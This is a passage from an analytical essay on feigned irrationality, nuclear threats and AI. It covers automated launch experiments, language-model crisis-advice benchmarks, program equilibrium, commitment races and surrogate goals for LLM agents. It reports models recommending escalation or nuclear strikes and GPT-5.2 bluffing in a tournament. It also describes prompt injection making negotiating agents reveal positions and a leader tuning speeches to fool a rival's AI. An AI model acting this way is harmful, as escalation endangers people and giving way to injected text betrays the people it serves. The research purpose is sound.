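| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
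| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon by accident | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs did not find the automated threat more believable, and they saw no clear increase in the risk of an accident. Yet they were about nine percentage points (about ten of the 117) less likely to support crossing the line. That figure comes from grouping their answers into support and everything else. On the full scale, automation raised opposition by 0.18 of a point, about half the effect of replacing the vague warning with an explicit threat.

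Schwartz and Horowitz call their results "somewhat inconsistent". Automation made the threat more believable to the public but not to MPs, and it clearly increased the willingness to back down in the first and third experiments but not in the second. The MPs' answers don't seem to come from a wish to please the researchers. The MPs saw both versions and could have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, but if they had been trying to please them, they would presumably have called the automated threat more believable as well.

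### Yielding to a threat that is no more believable

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two reasons why the MPs might have become more willing to back down. The MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when the opponent was a machine, which nobody can reason with, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought voters would more easily forgive a retreat from an unprecedented weapon.

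These explanations work differently in the earlier calculation, in which a target should yield if (*p* − *r*) × *H* > *d*. Easier excuses reduce *d*, what the target loses by giving in. Uncertainty about the estimate doesn't affect the calculation, which uses only the average chance of punishment, so that explanation works only if MPs dislike uncertainty for its own sake. A third possibility, I think, is that the MPs imagined a larger *H*. The survey asked about the chance of at least one nuclear explosion, and an automated system might cause more than one. An experimenter could test this by asking how many weapons people expected Russia to use.

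According to the 2025 draft, the threat's greater credibility accounted for over a quarter of automation's effect on the public's willingness to back down in the first experiment. Other causes, including fear of an accident, could account for the rest.

### When nobody can call it off

The accident question roughly measures *r*, the chance of punishment after yielding, because it asked about mistaken nuclear use even if NATO respected the red line. In the first experiment, automation raised respondents' estimate of this chance by more than 13 points, slightly more than it raised their estimate of *p*, the chance of nuclear use if NATO crossed the line. The gap, *p* − *r*, therefore did not grow. By this measure, automation gave the public no better reason to yield, although it made them more willing to. Among MPs, the gap fell from 12.2 to 10.9 points, a change small enough to be due to chance.

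Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of accidents could still help the threatener, because the target may back down to escape the risk. That makes sense if backing down would end the crisis and lead Russia to turn the system off. But if an accident is equally likely whatever NATO does, the risk is no reason to abandon Estonia. It might even be a reason to attack the launch system first. Kahn had this worry about forces that look trigger-happy.

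A perfectly reliable machine could offer better assurance than a madman because it has no moods and, like the fanatic with one fixed demand, acts only on a stated condition. But the condition in the scenario is broad. Sensors that look for strike aircraft could mistake a routine patrol for an attack, and a fully automated system would have no one like Petrov to notice the error. Hackers might also trick the system into launching.

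An override would reduce the danger but also weaken the threat. NATO may expect Putin to switch the machine off at the last moment, so the threat would be no more believable than one he made himself. Even without an override, Putin could take Estonia and then program the machine to protect an invasion of Latvia. To feel safe after yielding, NATO would have to trust the machine to follow its rule and Putin not to write a new one.

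### Would anyone believe the claim?

In both versions of the scenario, respondents read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order to the Russian military. The automated version added that the system "has been turned on". Schwartz and Horowitz chose this wording to compare the two threats in a strong form. Respondents therefore had good reason to accept that the machine existed, and the results do not show whether people would believe a leader who said he had automated his nuclear weapons, or how they would respond to a possible bluff.

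Many respondents still seem to have doubted that the automated threat would be carried out. Taken literally, the automated version meant that crossing the line would almost certainly lead to a launch, but the MPs put the chance at 39 per cent on average. They may have expected an override or a malfunction, or not believed the scenario.

A real government would have more to doubt, including whether the system is on. Suppose automation adds 12.3 points to the perceived chance of nuclear use when the target is sure that it is. If the target thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that the system is on, and would treat the threat as an ordinary one if it were off, automation adds about 3 points. Automation could even lower the perceived chance if a suspected bluff made the leader's other threats less believable.

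In their later article, Schwartz and Horowitz write that their results suggest a "reasonable non-zero probability" of automation might be enough to make states consider backing down. This may be true, but the experiments are not evidence for it because they never varied how likely the system was to exist.

A government has no way to show what program is running in a bunker that is as simple as throwing a steering wheel out of the car in view of the other driver in a game of chicken. Schwartz and Horowitz think that states are very unlikely to share the source code, since an enemy could search it for weaknesses. Published code might also differ from the code in use. A government could demonstrate the system in a test, but a hidden officer could be pressing the button. Even a genuine test would show only that the system works, not that it is on today or that nobody can override it.

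The target would have to rely on less direct evidence. A leader who publicly announces the system stakes his reputation on it, and spies or intercepted messages might support the claim, though a bluffing government could plant false messages. Schwartz and Horowitz expect such claims to be more believable from a leader who is losing a war, or from an autocrat who does not trust his own military. Recent progress in AI also makes the technology plausible. But leaders usually hate to give up control over such decisions, which makes the claim harder to believe.

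If automated threats work, a leader can gain by claiming to have a system he has not built, without the risk of an accident. A careful opponent will know this and discount the claim. A leader caught lying will also find it harder to make the claim again.

Such a bluff would be close to the one Nixon asked his aides to make, but with a computer, rather than the president, as the one nobody can restrain. It might do less harm at home than the act Schwartz tested in 2023, because a leader who blames a machine can stay calm and reasonable. But voters might think it mad to hand nuclear weapons to a computer. The automation experiments surveyed only people in the threatened country, so they don't show how voters in the threatening country would react.

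### Promises of human control

China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have all said they will keep AI out of key decisions about using nuclear weapons, according to Horowitz. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should stay in control of such weapons. When Schwartz and Horowitz published their paper in January 2026, Russia had made no such pledge.

The nuclear powers have been less willing to accept a rule from the United Nations. In December 2025 the General Assembly passed resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The draft demanded "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained. Russia, North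 Korea and Israel voted against it, as did the United States, Britain and France, which had already made similar promises themselves.

The United States seems to have objected to international regulation rather than to human control. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation complained that a companion resolution on military AI could lead to "a global governance regime" for the technology.

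In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". His remarks, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), did not mention nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

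Putin joined Trump and Xi for a meeting in Shenzhen the same day. They announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated the old formula that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". But their joint statement set out no steps for managing those risks, and the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports no promise from Russia about automated launch.

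A promise to involve a human can also rule out very little. Dead Hand would have met Bessent's description, because an officer in a bunker made the final decision. The promise also allows AI that only advises or analyses. In March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces called AI "integral" to his command's mission, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

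Schwartz and Horowitz want a binding treaty against automated launch, and they want its members to write the ban into their own laws. They admit that checking compliance would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. They also recommend protecting nuclear forces well enough to survive a first strike, since a government that is sure it could retaliate has less reason to build a Dead Hand.

A government that cannot prove its automated launch system is on would find it just as hard to prove the system is off, so others could not verify a promise to keep humans in control of launches. Such a promise could still make bluffing harder. If China or the United States claimed in a crisis that a computer now controlled its missiles, it would contradict its own public commitments, and opponents could cite those commitments as a reason to doubt the claim. Russia has made no such promise, so it could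 make the same claim without contradicting itself.

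## Human leaders with AI advisers: whether a mad threat becomes more or less believable

Horowitz points out that leaders want to keep their options open when a conflict escalates. They are therefore more likely to ask an AI for a recommendation than to let it launch missiles. A rival who knows that a leader has such an AI adviser might find the leader's mad threat easier or harder to believe. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but researchers have studied what models recommend in crises and how far people follow AI advice, and simple arithmetic can relate those findings to the question.

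### A leader with a competent adviser

Good advice can make a threat more believable. Kenealy, Ollerenshaw and Lee (2023), in *Observable Bounds of Rationality and Credibility in International Relations*, argue that a leader who makes a threat has to guess how bad the consequences of fighting and of backing down will be. An inexperienced or badly informed leader may find that fighting is worse than he expected, and back down. They suggest this may have happened to Barack Obama, who called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line in 2012 and chose not to use force a year later. A pilot survey gave their theory what they call suggestive support.

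They did not study AI, but a good AI adviser would be one more reason to think that a leader has worked out the costs, which makes madness harder to feign. Suppose the target of a threat estimates how the leader's cost of backing down compares with his cost of fighting. The estimate is uncertain, and more so for a poorly informed leader, who may not know the costs himself. The table gives the chance that the leader will fight, assuming that the target's uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for a well-advised leader and 2 for a poorly informed one.

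| Target's best guess | Well-advised leader | Poorly informed leader |
|---|---|---|
| Backing down costs him 1 more than fighting | 84% | 69% |
| Fighting costs him 1 more than backing down | 16% | 31% |

The top row is the case Kenealy and colleagues describe, in which competence makes the threat more credible. The bottom row is closer to the madman's case, because carrying out the threat would hurt the leader more than dropping it. In that row, the good adviser halves the threat's credibility, since the target has less reason to fear that the leader has miscalculated.

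These effects depend on the target's opinion of the adviser, which may be wrong. Horowitz argues that people tend to overrate a new technology early on and may underrate it later, when it has improved. A target that overrates a rival leader's AI will think he is better advised than he is, while one that underrates it may take his reliance on it as a sign of recklessness.

A leader could also try to look mad by overruling his adviser. Nixon wanted his aides to say that they could not restrain him, and the Soviet ambassador could at least watch Kissinger's face to judge whether he meant it. A modern leader could leak a record in which his AI urged him to back down and he refused. But he could have written the question to get that advice, asked it repeatedly until he got a suitable answer, or forged the whole exchange.

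### When advisers recommend a bluff

An adviser might recommend the madman strategy to leaders who would not have thought of it. To see how this would affect the tactic, suppose a target thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival leader is mad. Suppose also that 80 per cent of mad leaders make a threat in a crisis, and so do 20 per cent of sane ones.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 leaders are mad, and that 80 of them make the threat, along with 180 of the 900 sane leaders. Mad leaders then make 80 of the 260 threats, so a threat should raise the target's belief that the leader is mad from 10 to 31 per cent. If AI advisers persuade more sane leaders to bluff, so that 60 per cent of them make the threat, sane leaders make 540 threats and mad leaders make only 80 of the 620 total, or 13 per cent.

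| Sane leaders who make the threat | Belief that a leader who threatens is mad |
|---|---|
| 5%, because advisers usually warn against it | 64% |
| 20%, without advisers | 31% |
| 60%, because advisers often recommend it | 13% |

As with the sellers who all demanded 0.6, the tactic loses force as more people use it. Advice to bluff therefore helps a leader most when his rivals think he isn't getting it. Cautious advisers make a mad threat more believable, because when nearly every sane leader would keep quiet, a leader who threatens looks much more likely to be mad.

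The target cares less about the leader's sanity than about whether he will carry out the threat. If mad leaders always do so and sane ones never do, the threat's credibility equals the probability that he is mad, as the target judges it, which falls from 31 to 13 per cent when bluffing becomes common. But an adviser that favours escalation may also persuade some sane leaders to carry out their threats. If about one in five of the sane leaders who made threats did so, credibility would return to 31 per cent, with the increase due to bad advice rather than madness.

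### What models have recommended

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) thought AI was more likely to be used to advise people than to be given the authority to act. But they warned that people might carry out its recommendations with so little thought that the AI would in effect be in charge.

Their own experiment tested models that could act. In each simulation, eight copies of one model led eight invented countries for 14 days and chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated, often suddenly, even when the game began without a crisis. In that version, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26, on a scale where a nuclear strike counted for 60 and a peaceful gesture for −2. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons.

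The strangest results came from a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. About 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear strikes, and it explained one of them: "We have it! Let's use it." It wrote this in private reasoning that no rival could read, so its apparent madness was not an act.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, came closer to testing advice. They asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to recommend a response to the US president in a crisis with China near Taiwan. They then had three OpenAI models simulate such teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 did so for 10, and GPT-4o for 9.

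GPT-3.5 was more willing than the other two models to fire on Chinese vessels, and it became even more willing when the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalating the crisis. An adviser that misreads its instructions this way could make a sane leader more dangerous, regardless of how he wanted his rivals to see him.

These models are now several generations old. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the data company Scale AI ran a later test, the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 scenarios without named countries and then put different countries into them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smallest Llama 3.1 model recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also tended to give less aggressive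 advice to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

Its successor, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), is more useful here because it separates threats from action. In 76 crisis scenarios, eight models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. They recommended a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent of their answers, depending on the model. Recommendations of nuclear use ranged from none for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.9 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also the model that most often chose to do nothing.

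An adviser that favoured bluffing would recommend many threats and few attacks, but so would one that believed in ordinary deterrence. The answers don't show whether a model expected the leader to carry out the threat if it failed, and none of the options was to pretend to be irrational. The threats may also not have been good advice, since opponents in Payne's tournament backed down after only 27 per cent of such threats.

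On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of cases when advising North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this variation may reflect each country's known policy. In a small sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. If leaders followed such advice, a nuclear threat from the United States would be stronger evidence of an unusual leader than the same threat from North Korea.

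Jensen and colleagues have not yet put the same questions to human experts, so we can't tell whether these models recommend threats more or less often than the human advisers they might replace. That comparison determines whether the models would raise or lower the 20 per cent in the worked example. In ordinary bargaining, models may give in more easily than people. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites research in which models negotiating with people conceded on trades where a person would have held out.

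### Whether people follow the advice

People who negotiate with AI help often change or ignore its suggestions. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play the chip-trading game that Qian and colleagues designed. Each person played once with an adviser that suggested moves, once with a coach that commented on the player's own plan, and once with a delegate that could make the move without approval. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players chose on each turn whether to use the help.

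The adviser was the most popular option, preferred by 44 per cent of players, against 19 per cent for the delegate. But 28 per cent of players never used it to make an offer, and only about half of the completed trades in those games came from offers made with its help. Those trades created more joint value, averaging 3.2 points compared with 2.7, yet groups with an adviser did no better overall than groups without AI. Groups with a delegate seemed to do better, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

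Zhu and colleagues think that players moderated the advice to fit their own cautious ideas of a fair trade. Time pressure may also have contributed, because players had 60 seconds per turn and spent about ten of them waiting for the model. If leaders treat advice the same way, they may turn a recommendation to sound unhinged into an ordinary stern warning.

Soldiers may judge better than most people how far to trust an algorithm's advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a military target. The cadets then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. They were less likely than 702 members of the public from nine countries to trust the algorithm too much or too little.

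Following a machine's wrong advice and rejecting its correct advice can both be deadly. In 1988 a computer on the American warship *Vincennes* correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its answer and shot the airliner down. A leader can eventually learn how often a machine identifies aircraft correctly, because there is a right answer to check against, but he will have few chances to learn whether its advice about looking mad is any good.

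The worked example can roughly incorporate the findings on advice and compliance. Suppose half of sane leaders do whatever the adviser recommends, and the other half make a threat 20 per cent of the time, as before. If the adviser always recommended a threat, 60 per cent of sane leaders would make one and the target's belief would fall to 13 per cent, as calculated earlier. If it recommended threats only as often as the models in the nuclear benchmark did, 14 to 21 per cent of sane leaders would make one, and the target's belief would be between 30 and 39 per cent, about the same as without advisers or somewhat higher.

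On these numbers, the models' unprompted advice would not make mad threats common enough to make the tactic ineffective. But the benchmark's scenarios are not a sample of real crises, and a leader who already likes the madman strategy would ask how to look mad instead of asking a neutral question. The model's help might make his performance more convincing.

### AI advice in government

Governments already use AI to support military decisions. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US military used the Maven Smart System extensively in its war against Iran. The system combines data from many sources to help identify targets, and it reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. Ukraine uses the Delta software to combine battlefield data, and Israel used the Gospel and Lavender systems to recommend targets in Gaza.

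Officials have also experimented with language models. Rivera and colleagues cite a July 2023 report that the US Defense Department was testing five language models as planners in a simulated conflict, and Jensen and colleagues mention a State Department hub that encourages diplomats to try AI in their work. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) imagine a meeting of the president's advisers and argue that AI would affect the speed of decisions, the officials' perceptions and their tendency towards groupthink.

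None of these accounts describes a head of government asking a model whether to threaten another country or whether to appear mad when doing so. Such a conversation would probably be secret, and a leader could have it without breaking a promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Jensen and colleagues count seven nuclear-armed states that have made this promise in some form, including Russia, although Schwartz and Horowitz had found no Russian pledge.

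### How a target reacts to a rival's AI

An AI adviser can change a threat's credibility only if the target knows or suspects that the leader has one. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* predicts that governments will put more effort into finding out how rivals use AI, but there is little evidence about how they would react to what they found. Zhu and colleagues hid the use of AI from the other players, so their experiment cannot show whether people judge an offer differently when they know a machine suggested it. Participants in Fu and colleagues' experiment knew they faced an AI, but the AI was their opponent, not an opponent's adviser.

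Two survey experiments with American national security experts come closer to addressing this question. *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making* reports that the experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. Their decisions also changed when a rival's forces used AI. In the Cato Institute's *Perceptions of AI and Crisis Decision Making*, which appears to summarise the same research, Erik Lin-Greenberg concludes that AI can change how leaders see their rivals.

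The experts' caution could help a leader who is only pretending to be mad. If the target's AI concludes that he is bluffing, officials may hesitate to act on a machine's judgement when a mistake could mean war.

Christopher Whyte ran two large crisis simulations in which military and policy professionals had no AI, AI that supported their decisions, or AI that could make decisions itself. The VCU Wilder School describes the research as being about how people cope with an unfamiliar technology during a crisis. A similar simulation could test the madman strategy by having the rival leader rant and telling some of the players that he has an AI adviser.

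### Asking the rival's model

If the target knows which model its rival consults, it can ask the same model about the rival's problem. League and Dawson suggest that an adversary's decisions may be easier to predict if one knows which models it uses and for what kinds of problems.

An AI adviser's recommendation can depend heavily on the model. In the English version of Touchent's game, GPT-5.2 always recommended a nuclear launch. Claude Opus 4.6 never recommended one when the two sides were level, but did in 90 per cent of runs when its own side was losing badly. To judge a threat, a target would therefore need to know which model its rival was using and how the rival saw the situation.

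In the worked example, the target can consult the rival's model to learn which row of the table applies. If the model usually recommends a threat in this crisis, the threat is weak evidence of madness, and the target's belief that the leader is mad should rise only to 13 per cent. If the model nearly always advises against a threat and sane leaders usually listen, that belief should rise to 64 per cent. So a shared adviser doesn't always expose a pretender, and can make him look mad when he ignores advice the target knows he received.

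A target that consults the same model as its rival will often predict the rival's actions poorly. In the nuclear benchmark, all five answers to the same question agreed in only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. In 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Touchent found that the advice can also depend on the language of the question. The rival may give the model secret documents, or guess that the target is consulting it too and deliberately do something else.

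### Seeing through the act

A target could instead ask its AI whether the leader is really mad. Suppose the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, both for mad leaders and for pretenders, and the threat has already raised the target's estimate of the chance that he is mad to 31 per cent. If the AI judges that he is pretending, the estimate should fall to 10 per cent, its level before the threat. If the AI judges that he is mad, it should rise to 64 per cent. An imperfect AI would therefore make some pretenders less believable and others more so.

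No published study seems to have measured how well AI can infer a leader's character from his behaviour. The older evidence is discouraging. Lamparth and colleagues told their models that the players were all pacifists, or all "aggressive sociopaths", and found no significant difference in what the simulated teams did. A model that predicts the same behaviour from both types can hardly use a leader's behaviour to tell which type he is. Newer models may do better, but nobody seems to have repeated this test on them.

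Recognising a bluff may also matter less than expected. Payne found that GPT-5.2 consistently failed to back up its threats and that its opponents noticed. They still backed down about as often against GPT-5.2 as against Claude, whose actions matched its statements more closely.

A leader who feigns madness has an advantage if he can use the same AI as the target. He can test drafts of his speeches on it and revise them until its output rates the speaker as mad. The AI's usual accuracy would then be a poor guide to whether it was right about him. The target could reduce this risk by keeping its choice of model secret, or by relying on evidence that the leader cannot easily rehearse, such as intercepted orders and the movements of his forces.

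## Negotiating agents that can prove a commitment or deflect a threat

Feigning madness works only while the target has to guess what a leader will do. A software agent, unlike a human leader, might be able to show the target the program that will make its decision, and pretending to be irrational would then be pointless.

### Two programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes two computer users who each decide whether to let the public use their spare disk space. Suppose each gets 2 if both share and 1 if neither does. If only one shares, that user gets 0 and the other gets 3. Each user gets 1 more by refusing than by sharing, whatever the other does, so both refuse, as in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

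Now suppose that each user submits a program to make the choice, and each program can read the other's text. Both users submit this one: "If the other program is identical to this one, share. Otherwise, refuse." The texts match, so both share and get 2. A user who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other program then refuses. Neither user can gain by changing his program, which makes the pair a *program equilibrium*.

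The same method works in the game of chicken. If both cars run the program "swerve if the other program is identical, otherwise go straight", both drivers get 0. A driver who submits a different program faces a car that goes straight, so he loses at least 1. The threat to go straight has a credibility of 1, although both drivers are sane and neither is pretending otherwise. Because the other driver can read the program, he also knows that it will swerve if he complies, an assurance that an erratic madman cannot give.

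However, letting agents read each other's programs does not determine who gets what. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what he could guarantee himself if all the others tried to hurt him. In chicken that minimum is −1, so the possible outcomes include both a truce and one where A wins 1 and B loses 1. A can aim for the second with a program that always goes straight. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that programs that ignore each other and play an ordinary equilibrium are also in program equilibrium. Bad outcomes can therefore persist, as when two programs always refuse to share.

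Requiring an exact match is also fragile, since one stray character makes both programs refuse to cooperate. Oesterheld (2018) proposed an alternative in *Robust program equilibrium*. In the version that *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes, the program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 per cent. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its choice. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain that ends, after 20 steps on average, when one cooperates outright and the others copy it. A program that always refuses gets cooperation only 5 per cent of the time.

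This method works even when nobody understands how the other program reaches its decisions, so it could suit language models. It would also expose a bluff, because a buyer with a private copy of a seller's agent could try every possible offer and find the lowest one it accepts, however furiously it rejects the rest. A seller has a reason to allow this test only if its agent really will refuse anything under $80. Refusing to share a copy might therefore look like evidence of a bluff, though sellers also have other reasons for secrecy, such as fear of hackers.

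### What a rival cannot check

In Tennenholtz's model, one computer runs both programs, so each side knows that the program it reads is the one that runs. Rival companies and governments rarely have a computer they both trust.

The behaviour of an agent built on a language model depends on its weights (the numbers set in training) and its instructions. A seller could show buyers an agent instructed to refuse anything under $80, then run the same model with an added instruction to accept $40 on the last day. The seller could also show the true instructions but retrain the model overnight.

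An accurate copy may not be enough either, because an agent is not committed to a demand if a well-crafted message can make it back down. In the MIT competition, injected instructions got agents to reveal their positions.

An agent's owner may also overrule it. Suppose a seller's agent demands $80 of the $100 it is dividing with a buyer, and both sides get nothing if they fail to agree. The seller might step in and accept $40. The buyer gets $20 if he yields and $60 if he holds out and the seller steps in, so he should hold out if he thinks the chance of her stepping in is more than one in three. As with automated launch, giving up the override would strengthen the threat but leave nobody to correct mistakes. If the seller keeps the override, the buyer again has to judge what a person will do, and she may gain by seeming not to care about the money.

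### The race to commit first

Even commitments that both sides can verify may lead to disaster. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considered agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences. He called them bullies, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards, because they usually give in to credible threats. When two of them meet, the first to commit wins. By "first" he meant the order in which they learn about each other, not clock time. An agent that learns of its rival's commitment before making its own has to adapt, so each has a reason to commit early, before it has thought things through.

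The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of what they are dividing, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Suppose there are 100 units. If neither commits, they get 50 each. If one commits, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both commit, they get nothing.

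Let *c* be the chance that the other side commits. Committing is worth 60(1 − *c*), and waiting is worth 40*c* + 50(1 − *c*). These are equal when *c* is 0.2, so in equilibrium each side commits 20 per cent of the time, and both commit 4 per cent of the time. The table repeats the calculation for larger demands.

| Demand | Chance that each side commits | Chance that both get nothing | Each side expects |
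|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 75 | 50% | 25% | 37.5 |
| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

Both sides here are sane, and both would be better off if neither could commit. Faster verification would prevent most collisions by letting the slower side see the other's commitment in time, but the slower side would then have to accept the smaller share.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each try to protect themselves by committing to punish anyone who bullies them, but they use different formulas for a fair division. Each one's reasonable request counts as bullying under the other's formula, and they end up in all-out war.

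Kokotajlo considered the objection that people rarely fight over threats like these. He replied that people cannot easily bind themselves, whereas an AI can do so by altering its code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily she had no way to commit to it. He also considered the objection that a clever AI would see the disaster coming, and replied that it might commit before becoming that clever. He described his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held".

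*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a post on LessWrong, recommends a rule from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky for making unfair commitments unprofitable. If an even split is fair and the other side demands 60 of the 100 units, the target should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the other side gets slightly less than 50 on average. For a demand of 90, the probability should be slightly below 5/9. Nobody who knows the rule can gain by demanding more than half, and an honest disagreement about what is fair still usually ends in a deal.

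*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* objects that the rule deters only rivals who take it into account. A rival may commit to 60 before learning about the rule, expecting to meet someone who will yield. The target chose its policy without waiting to see its rival's, and the rival may do so for the same reason. The essay still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more counterparts will accept fair demands.

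The essay also distinguishes bargaining from the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players agree on the outcome they want to reach together and conditional programs can get them there. In bargaining, A might submit a program that gives A 60 if the other program is identical and refuses otherwise, while B submits one that splits the money evenly on the same condition. The programs differ, so both refuse and neither player gets anything.

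*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that an agent can avoid a commitment race by not simulating its rival until after making its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a "potentially fatal flaw". The author now claims only that the proposed solution might stop a slight overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster.

### Moving the threat to a harmless target

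The target can also try to make threats less harmful. A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that an agent's owner gives it so that rivals will threaten that goal instead of something the owner values. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, gives the example of an agent that strongly wants no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across to exist. A blackmailer could then threaten to make the sphere rather than to kill someone. Such spheres hardly ever exist, so the new goal should not affect the agent's other decisions.

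*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical example. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on the advertisements.

Suppose leaving the market costs Bob $300 and earns Alice $300, and the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000. Bob's agent gives in to 70 per cent of threats, and Alice carries out half of the threats it refuses, or 15 per cent of all threats. The table shows the average result per threat.

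| | Advertisements | Burning money |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's loss from giving in | $210 | $210 |
| Bob's loss from threats carried out | $150 | $0 |
| Alice's net gain | $195 | $195 |

Bob is $150 better off, and Alice is no worse off. This is a simple example of a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to how agents bargain that benefits all of them whatever their original strategies were.

Bob's agent has to treat the two threats alike. If it gave in to only half of the threats to burn money, Alice's gain from them would fall to $125 and she would go back to advertisements. If it gave in to them more often than to real threats, Bob would lose more to extortion. Even if the agent treats both threats exactly alike, Alice has no reason to switch to threatening to burn money. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less willing to yield to real threats, or by having it treat $95 of burnt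 money like $100 of advertisements.

Alice also has to believe that the agent cares about burnt money. Baumann points out that an agent with a surrogate goal has a reason to hide it, because revealing it invites threats. He suggests announcing the goal before adopting it, or building it in from the start. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, he adds that each side may not know how attractive the other finds each kind of threat. If Alice secretly owns the local newspaper, the advertisements might cost her only $20, and she would rather print them than burn $100.

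The CLR agenda also warns that protection may encourage Bob to bargain harder. If he tells his agent to give in only 20 per cent of the time, Alice's average gain from threatening to burn money falls to $20. If she expects this, she has little reason to accept the arrangement.

Feigned irrationality can still work against an agent with a surrogate goal. Alice can still rant that she doesn't care about losing $100, and Bob's agent may still believe her. The surrogate goal helps Bob when his agent wrongly decides that she is bluffing, because he then loses nothing.

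### Surrogate goals in language-model agents

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt the money-burning goal. They had GPT-4 draft 101 threat scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tries to make a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory by threatening either to spread damaging rumours or to burn an amount of its own money equal to the damage. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often each model gave in.

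The researchers compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. In the second, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to answer threats to burn money as it had answered the matching real threats. The third used three separate requests to detect a surrogate threat, rewrite it as a real one and answer the rewritten version. The model answering the last request never saw the surrogate threat, so it could not dismiss it as harmless. The fourth method was the same as the third, except that the researchers also trained a model to do the rewriting.

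The main test compared how often a model gave in to surrogate threats with how often it had originally given in to real ones. The researchers also used 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for other reasons, such as a bush fire, to check whether the new goal affected decisions that involved no threat.

| Method | Match between surrogate and real threats | Typical change in decisions without threats |
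|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Poor | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | 1 to 5 points at most, depending on the model |

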